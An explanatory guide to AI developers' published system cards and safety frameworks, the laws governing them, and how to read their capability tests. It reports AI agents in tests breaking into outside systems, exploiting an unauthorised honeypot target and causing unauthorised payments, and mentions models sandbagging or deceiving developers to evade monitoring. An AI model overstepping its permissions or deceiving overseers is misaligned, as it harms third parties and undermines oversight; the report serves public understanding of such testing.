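# Risk assessments that AI developers publish before release, compared with those for drugs, aircraft and banks

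## What a pre-release risk assessment is, and who publishes one

A pre-release risk assessment is a study of what could go wrong with a product, done by its maker before customers can use it. Drug companies, aircraft manufacturers and banks have produced comparable studies for decades, usually for a regulator. The companies that build the most capable AI models now produce them too, and publish a large part of them. These models are large language models, programs that write text and computer code and can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Before release, the developers test them for dangers that range from responding badly to a suicidal user to helping with biological weapons. They then describe the tests, the findings and their reasons for releasing the model in a document that can run to 200 pages.

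### The basic terms and steps

If a family with a small child moves into a house with a garden pond, the pond is a *hazard*, something that can cause harm. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Here, that means the chance that the child falls in and the possibility that a child who falls in may drown. A fence with a self-closing gate is a *safeguard*. It lowers the risk but doesn't change the hazard, since the water is just as deep. Somebody may still prop the gate open, and the risk that remains with the fence in place is the *residual risk*.

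Methodical parents would first list the pond's dangers, such as drowning and broken glass in the mud. They would then measure how deep the water is and check whether the child can open the back door. If the risk they estimated was higher than the most they were willing to accept, they would add safeguards and estimate it again. Then they would decide whether the child may play outside. A careful family would also ask a neighbour to inspect the fence, because people are poor judges of their own work, and would keep checking it, because gates rust and children learn to climb.

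AI developers go through the same steps. For example, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. One danger it names is that the model helps people with only basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. A stated path from a model's ability to a specific harm is a *threat model*. Anthropic measures the ability with expert panels and automated tests, then compares the results with a *capability threshold*, a described level of dangerous ability, here labelled CB-1. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model crosses CB-1, and treats it as though it does.

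That decision takes the safeguards into account. Automatic filters screen conversations in real time, access controls limit who may bypass the filters, and security measures protect the model against theft. Anthropic also pays a bounty for reports of weaknesses and is prepared to respond rapidly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. It judged the remaining risk with these safeguards to be "low, but still not negligible", and released the model. Outside testers contributed evidence, though Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

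CB-1 is a level of ability, so it marks the size of the hazard, whereas the parents' limit for the pond was an amount of risk. Much of what developers measure before release is also the size of a hazard, and much of the rest is how well safeguards hold up against people who try to get around them. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe from these measurements takes a further argument, which relies a good deal on judgement.

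### Frameworks, cards and reports

Developers publish three main kinds of document about these risks, under names that vary from company to company.

A *safety framework* is a standing policy in which a company lists the dangers it will test for, sets thresholds, and promises what it will do when a model crosses one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) commits the company to identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk, detecting when a model reaches them, and preparing measures in response. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Because a framework is a promise about future assessments, it is not itself a risk assessment.

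Some frameworks also commit developers to more than others. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, found measures against misuse of a deployed model in all twelve. Capability thresholds appeared in nine, as did conditions for halting a deployment. Only seven stated an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, which specialists call *elicitation*. Without elicitation, a developer may underestimate what the model can do.

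A *system card*, which some developers call a model card, is a risk assessment that a developer publishes with a particular model. It describes the safety tests, the safeguards and the reasons for release.

A *risk report* is also an assessment, but it is periodic and covers all of a developer's models together. Anthropic publishes a card with each release and risk reports on a separate schedule. The latest risk report appeared in August 2026 and covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July. Each card explains how the new model changes the overall assessment in the most recent risk report, so a reader who opens only the card gets the new test results and the conclusion but may miss much of the argument. On CB-1, for instance, Anthropic refers readers to the risk report for its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is not negligible.

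### How the documents developed

The model card began as a short sheet to accompany any trained model, stating what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. They were concerned that a tool might work well on average but badly for, say, older men.

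OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the form differently in its system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023. The card described what early versions of the model would do for a user with bad intentions, and how far safety training had changed that. More than fifty outside experts helped test the model. One group tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

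METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks, and the first company framework followed in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined them later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google also promised there to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments, according to Fortune (2025), which recalled the pledge when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out without a model card. California and the European Union have since turned part of this voluntary practice into law.

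### What each developer publishes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI division) publish the fullest assessments. The table lists the latest assessment from each. Where the length or headings come from a developer's previous card, the table names that card.

| Developer | Latest card or report | Date | Length | Main headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | More than 200 pages (5.1 card) | In the 5.1 card: RSP evaluations; cyber; safeguards and harmlessness; agentic safety; alignment assessment; model welfare assessment; capabilities |
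| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 System Card | 17 November 2026 | About 28,000 words (GPT-6 Astra card) | Safety overview; model data and training; internal deployment; preparedness assessment; model safety and behaviour; alignment and monitorability |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report | October 2026 | More than 30 pages | Safety and security mitigations; frontier safety, including external testing and misuse risk |

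Anthropic has kept its format fairly stable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major card at length, goes through the November document in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The section numbers he gives for the RSP evaluations, cyber, safeguards and agentic safety match those in the September card. "Agentic safety" concerns models that act on a computer as well as answer questions. The section on model welfare is about whether the model might have interests, and drug and aircraft files have no counterpart to it.

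OpenAI publishes more often and in smaller pieces, on a website it calls the Deployment Safety Hub. It published five documents in eleven weeks in 2026, starting with the full card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two related models, followed on 7 October. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on 26 October, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-sciences model, came out on 30 October. The full GPT-6.2 card followed on 17 November. To learn what OpenAI found about one of the smaller models, a reader may need both an addendum and its parent card.

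The cards also change after publication. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that within four weeks the company rewrote parts of the alignment section, removed a chart, corrected the scores on a health test it had run with the wrong settings, and added appendices on other products. Two people who quote the card may be quoting different texts, so citations should include the version's date.

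Google DeepMind puts the full results of its evaluations and its mitigation plans into safety reports, and summarises them in model cards. At Anthropic, by contrast, the card is the long document. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers on pages 21 to 31, with separate headings for the threat models, the comparison with thresholds, outside testing, and whether the model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

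Other developers publish cards as well. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, indexes 28 entries from nine developers. The newest from Meta is for Muse Spark 1.3 (September 2026), and the only one from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is for Grok 4.6 (August 2026). Entries from Chinese developers include DeepSeek V4-Pro (August 2026) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026). Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. xAI's covers malicious use and loss of control, and puts more weight on numerical benchmarks than most frameworks do. None of the twelve frameworks in the December 2025 review came from a Chinese developer. If a company has set no public threshold, readers can still see the model's scores on its card, but they can't check them against a prior commitment.

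### Inside one card: GPT-6.2

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives a fair idea of what these documents contain. The card opens with a change log and a safety overview, which summarizes the findings OpenAI considers most important. The next section covers data and training, and the one after covers *internal deployment*, which means the developer's own use of the model. Internal deployment belongs in a risk assessment because a model can do damage inside the company that built it before any customer uses it.

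The main part is the preparedness assessment, in which OpenAI measures the model against its framework. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the model's ability to speed up AI development. It sets two thresholds in each category. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. The Critical threshold is for models that pose an unprecedented kind of threat, which require safeguards even during development. The assessment's headings follow this scheme, so the biology section has one group of tests for the High threshold and another for the Critical one.

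OpenAI lists a further group of tests under each category as "additional informational assessments". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several exploratory biology tests, including Bio-Probe. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Such results help show what the model can do, but the tests listed under a threshold are a better starting point for checking whether OpenAI kept to its framework.

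The safeguards come next, starting with threat modelling. This order is odd, since a threat model explains what the capability tests were for, and newcomers would find it easier to read first. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the rest of the chapter: safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, real-time filters, security controls, and protection against distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

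One of the two remaining large sections covers the model's safety and behaviour in ordinary use. The other covers alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended) and monitorability (whether an overseer can spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers). It also includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which are part of the outside checking.

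The order of sections varies between OpenAI's cards. In the GPT-6.2 card, the preparedness assessment is section 2, and the biology tests start on page 7. In the GPT-6 Astra card, published eleven weeks earlier, the assessment is section 10 and starts on page 71, after robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment. Anyone comparing the two cards has to match their sections by heading.

### Which model, and which configuration

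Anthropic gives one model two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The two have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but different safeguards. Fable is open to all users and has strong filters in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to individuals and organisations it has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the current version keeps this arrangement.

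A test result for one configuration may or may not hold for the other. If Mythos can find security flaws in software, Fable has the same underlying ability, and a user who gets past Fable's filters can reach it. This is why Anthropic runs many of its tests for dangerous abilities on Mythos. But a test in which Fable's filters block a request is no evidence of what a Mythos user would get. Mythos also serves people other than vetted users, because Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and is available to every enterprise customer, ran on Mythos 5.1.

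Anthropic notes in each section of the card which configuration it tested, but the labels are not always reliable. In the summary of the 5.1 card, the company describes Mythos as having more permissive safeguards, but ten pages later it describes Mythos as having none. Two days after publishing the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Some results come from neither product. In the expert biology exercises for version 5.1, participants generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which has no safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model can do.

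Readers of other developers' reports also need to check which model and configuration each result describes. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the public service's protective filters, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for minors switched on, so the two sets of scores describe different systems. The GPT-6.2 card covers two models, Astra and Sol. Both reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but only Astra reaches High in AI self-improvement. Google's October safety report covers Gemini 4 Argon. On 10 November the company released another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A reader would need a statement from Google that the Argon findings apply to Carbon before relying on them for that model.

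## What the law requires developers to publish or hand over

No law in the European Union or the United States makes an AI developer wait for a regulator's approval before it releases a model. Developers must write down how they assess certain catastrophic risks, publish or hand over the results around the time of release, and report serious incidents afterwards. Their account of the risks must be honest, but they can release the model before any regulator has read it.

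The table compares the three laws that matter most to the large developers. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already apply, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The "operations" in the first row are the calculations used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's size.

| | European Union | California | New York |
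|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What they must write | Risk assessment and technical documentation; under the Code of Practice, a framework and a model report | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of risk from internal use | As in California, plus a statement of owners and contacts |
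| By when | Model report by the time of release | Transparency report before or at release; internal-use summaries normally every three months | As in California |
| Who sees it | The Commission's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use |
| Who may refuse a release | Nobody in advance; the Commission can restrict or recall a model later | Nobody | Nobody on safety grounds |
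| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The European Union

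The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to do damage across the whole European market. These developers must test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft, report serious incidents, and keep technical documentation to give the AI Office on request. The Act does not specify how a developer should decide that a risk is low enough.

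The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills in much of this detail ("GPAI" is general-purpose AI). Signing it is optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

For each model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a *model report*. The report describes the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluations, and gives the developer's reasons for concluding that the risk is acceptable. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

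The public may see much less than the AI Office receives, even when a developer publishes a system card. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if disclosed.

Besides disclosing information, signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each signatory writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office doesn't have to agree before the model is released.

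The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Its first case concerns tests at OpenAI and Anthropic last summer, in which AI agents reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on the case in October.

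On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open later that month or slip to January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not yet opened a formal proceeding or found that either company broke the law.

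The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers have contested the Act's reach on this point. Bloomberg's sources argued that the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code gives this view some support, because its signatories accept that model evaluations are integral "along the entire model lifecycle". If the exemption applies, the EU's rules will not cover a large part of what can go wrong before release.

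### California, New York and Illinois

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces a California law in force since January 2026. Every developer of a model above the size threshold must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card that contains this information counts as the transparency report.

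SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore doesn't require the parts of a system card that deal with suicidal users, hallucinations or model welfare. The definition also excludes harm done to people in separate incidents, however large the total.

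Large developers must also publish a safety framework. The law lists ten topics it must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal deployment, but doesn't say where the thresholds should be. A developer can be fined for breaking its published framework, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. It can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

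A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, and giving it to them mainly for testing doesn't count. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months without publishing anything about it. During that time it must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law.

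SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Only large developers face fines, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. In the EU, the maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million.

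New York's law follows California's closely, in places word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. It replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with one based on revenue, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had also prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed that rule, which has no equivalent in California.

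The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and nothing about the model's safety. The fine for not filing it is $1,000 a day. The power of New York's new AI office to write regulations and consider further reporting requirements may be a more important difference, because the duties there could grow without a new law.

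Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its main addition is that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Such an audit can show that a company ran the tests it promised, but it doesn't have to show that the tests were good or the model safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028. The firm sees the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. The maximum fines match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

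### Reporting incidents

Incident reports are one way to find out whether the predictions in a pre-release assessment were right. The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

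California and New York use the same narrow definition of a *critical safety incident*. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

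Under this wording, if an AI agent hacks another company, as in last summer's break-ins, but injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage, its developer has to report the incident only if the agent also deceived it in the way just described. The Code requires developers to report a serious cyberattack by a model within five days even if nobody gets hurt, although the dispute over research and testing matters here too.

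The reporting deadlines also run from different events. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or learns enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. The public learns little in either state, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information every year from January 2027, and New York's office will do so from 2028. Outsiders who want to compare a particular system card with what happened later will mostly depend on what the developer chooses to reveal.

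### Disclosure and proof of safety

A duty to disclose requires a company to describe its tests and results truthfully. Drug companies and aircraft makers have to prove safety to a regulator that can refuse approval. Anthropic, for example, judged Claude Fable 5.1's chemical and biological weapons risk to be "low, but still not negligible." California law asks for a candid summary of that finding, whereas a regulator with the power of approval would have had to decide whether the risk was low enough.

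California's lawmakers chose disclosure deliberately. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and an analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a much narrower bill with a "very light-touch approach". The bill's stated aims include giving the public and the government better evidence without burdening smaller companies. The legislature acknowledged in the text of the law that safety will depend partly on whether developers take due care. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles of AI governance, finds only partial or vague agreement, and questions whether disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk. Disclosure lets outsiders catch a weak assessment, but because the report may be published with the model, they might not be able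 to do so until people are already using it.

China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose public services can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the authorities review a chatbot before it can launch. They concentrate on unlawful and politically sensitive content, so a Chinese filing is weak evidence about the dangers that a Western safety framework covers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of the largest AI systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to submit the results to the science ministry. Operators don't need the ministry's consent to release a system.

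### What Congress may change

No US federal law requires a pre-release assessment. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), which cites the news site FedScoop. Federal law can override SB 53, and two proposals in Congress would do so.

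Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes duties that increase with a company's size. All developers of frontier models would publish transparency reports, and large ones would also need a framework and a yearly compliance audit. The very largest, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. Unlike the transparency reports and compliance audits, its assessment would judge safety, specifically whether the developer's safeguards are strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

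The bill still wouldn't require approval. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer challenged the order, the government would have to justify it by showing danger, without the developer having to prove the model safe. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. In exchange, states could no longer impose their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk, a clause aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

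Senate negotiators have discussed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

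Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

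## How to read the tests of a model's abilities and behaviour

The laws require developers to report their tests but mostly let them choose which tests to run. System cards contain four main kinds of evidence.

| Kind of test | What it measures | Usual elicitation | Safeguards | What would count as a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | How many of a fixed set of questions or tasks the model gets right | Tools, long reasoning, several attempts | Usually off | A score above a pass mark, often taken from human experts |
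| Uplift trial | How much better people do a task with the model than without it | Practice for participants, a model that doesn't refuse | Usually off | A large gap between the two groups |
| Expert probing | Whether specialists can get dangerous work out of the model, or get past its safeguards | The experts' own skill and time | Off to test abilities, on to test safeguards | Mostly a matter of expert judgement |
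| Audit of conduct | How often the model deceives, oversteps its permissions or sabotages work | Tempting situations and impossible tasks | Often off | Usually a higher rate than earlier models had, seldom a fixed limit |

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring, but it may only mean that the testers did too little to draw out the model's abilities. Readers should therefore look most closely at how the developer got its low scores.

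### Benchmarks and their pass marks

One of the biology benchmarks in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra consists of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The questions come from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly the score that one expert in five would beat, and Astra scored 55.8%.

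That result shows Astra answers written questions about failed experiments better than most virologists. It doesn't show that a beginner with Astra's help could grow a virus, which also takes practice with the equipment. OpenAI uses the benchmark as one of four indicators of whether the model could help a beginner. Astra passed three. As a precaution, OpenAI treats it as dangerous in this respect, but notes that laboratory studies with real people might change the conclusion.

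Whether a model passes can depend on how testers count its refusals. Another of the four benchmarks has 60 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people normally pick up in the laboratory, with a pass mark of 80%. Astra scored 63%, largely because it declined to answer many of the questions. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get a deliberately cautious upper limit. SecureBio ran the virology questions itself, left out the ones Astra refused, and got 57.8%, while OpenAI's cautious method gave 63.1%. Both methods are defensible, but anyone comparing scores from two cards needs to know which one each tester used.

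Comparisons between an old model and a new one can also mislead. In one set of biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. But attacker models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly, as OpenAI points out. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra's results on that half are better evidence of progress. Even if all of Astra's failures were in that half, it would still have refused about 95% of those prompts.

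### Elicitation and safeguards

Testers can bring out more of a model's ability by giving it better prompts, more tools, more time or more attempts, or by using a version without refusal training. These choices can change a result a great deal. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. On another test, which required models to exploit recently discovered browser flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns and 11.5%, a figure given only in a footnote, when OpenAI loosened the limits.

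OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Outside testers often have less time to look for them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra.

Effort matters most in expert probing, where there is no fixed list of questions. OpenAI's security specialists told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no hints. Astra used up to 64 sub-agents and had a working attack after 29 hours. The specialists then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. Irregular, a security lab, also tested Astra and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings are compatible because the targets were different, but a reader who had only Irregular's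 finding could have concluded that Astra couldn't break into hardened systems.

As with Claude Fable and Mythos, a result also depends on which safeguards were on. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it has in production, and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result applies to the model alone, not to the protected version that customers use.

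OpenAI tested its models Sol and Astra in simulated office software, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval. Real users get this policy by default. OpenAI counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. Without the policy, Sol caused them in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With it, Sol's rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's with it. Readers can learn more about the models' training from the results without the policy, and more about the product from the results with it.

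### The biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to assign them at random to work with or without it, as in a clinical trial, and compare the results. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two such "uplift" trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. In the virology trial, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card. So the newer model helped more than the older one, but measuring how much it helps compared with no AI also requires the score of people who worked without any.

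The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a different kind of exercise, which helped Anthropic judge whether the model had crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz quotes the main results. Teams had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements.

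Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold.

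The passages that Mowshowitz quotes don't mention a control group of people who attempted the same task without the model. The two most striking results are the participants' opinion of what they could have done alone and the graders' estimate, and neither comes from such a comparison.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. Thirteen out of 16 is 81%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 96%. If only 54% of all similar people would give that answer, 13 or more people in a sample of 16 would still give it about one time in 40. For 14 out of 16, the interval is about 62% to 98%. These calculations assume that the participants answered independently. But they worked in teams, and teammates who share a good or bad experience will tend to give the same answer, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

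A bigger sample would not fix the problem with self-report, because the participants had just spent 16 hours with the model and had to imagine the same 16 hours without it. Such estimates can be badly wrong. METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. AI tools are far better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. But the programmers misjudged even the direction of the effect on work they knew well.

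The graders' estimate avoids some of this bias because they were not judging their own work. At eight hours per working day, 15 days is seven and a half times as long as the teams had. But the estimate may have risen from 8.4 days because the reports were longer or more elaborate. Such reports take longer to reproduce, even if they bring nobody closer to building a weapon. It would help to know whether the graders knew which model had produced each report.

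The feasibility score is more informative because it is about whether the plans would work. But a low score could partly reflect the significant operational problems that the teams reported during the exercise. Anthropic says these problems involved particular products and tools and were not necessarily due to the model's abilities. A determined attacker might get around them, in which case the exercise understates the danger.

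Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this method would warn of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic could easily fix the first problem by announcing beforehand what would count as crossing, such as two reports scoring 6 out of 10. Readers could then check the decision against the result. Without a number set in advance, each modest improvement can look acceptable compared with the one before.

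### OpenAI's authorised-target test

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that in a new test GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI built the test after its models broke into Hugging Face while working on difficult security exercises.

The test uses some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into an assigned program and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, for instance in an internal server that distributes software packages. The server is easier to attack than the assigned program, so a model that keeps failing at its task has an incentive to take the flag from there instead. The model has no permission to touch the server, and it fails the test if it takes that flag or makes a serious attempt to. This kind of trap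 is called a *honeypot*.

The announcement mentions the lack of production safeguards only for Sol, but the card makes clear that both models were tested without them, so the comparison is fair. The card's figure for Sol differs from the announcement's. It is 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and 59.6% in a slightly updated version that OpenAI added on 22 September. OpenAI may have counted different things. The 59.6% is the share of cases in which Sol attempted to exploit the honeypot, and it succeeded in 53.0%. Astra made no attempt in either version.

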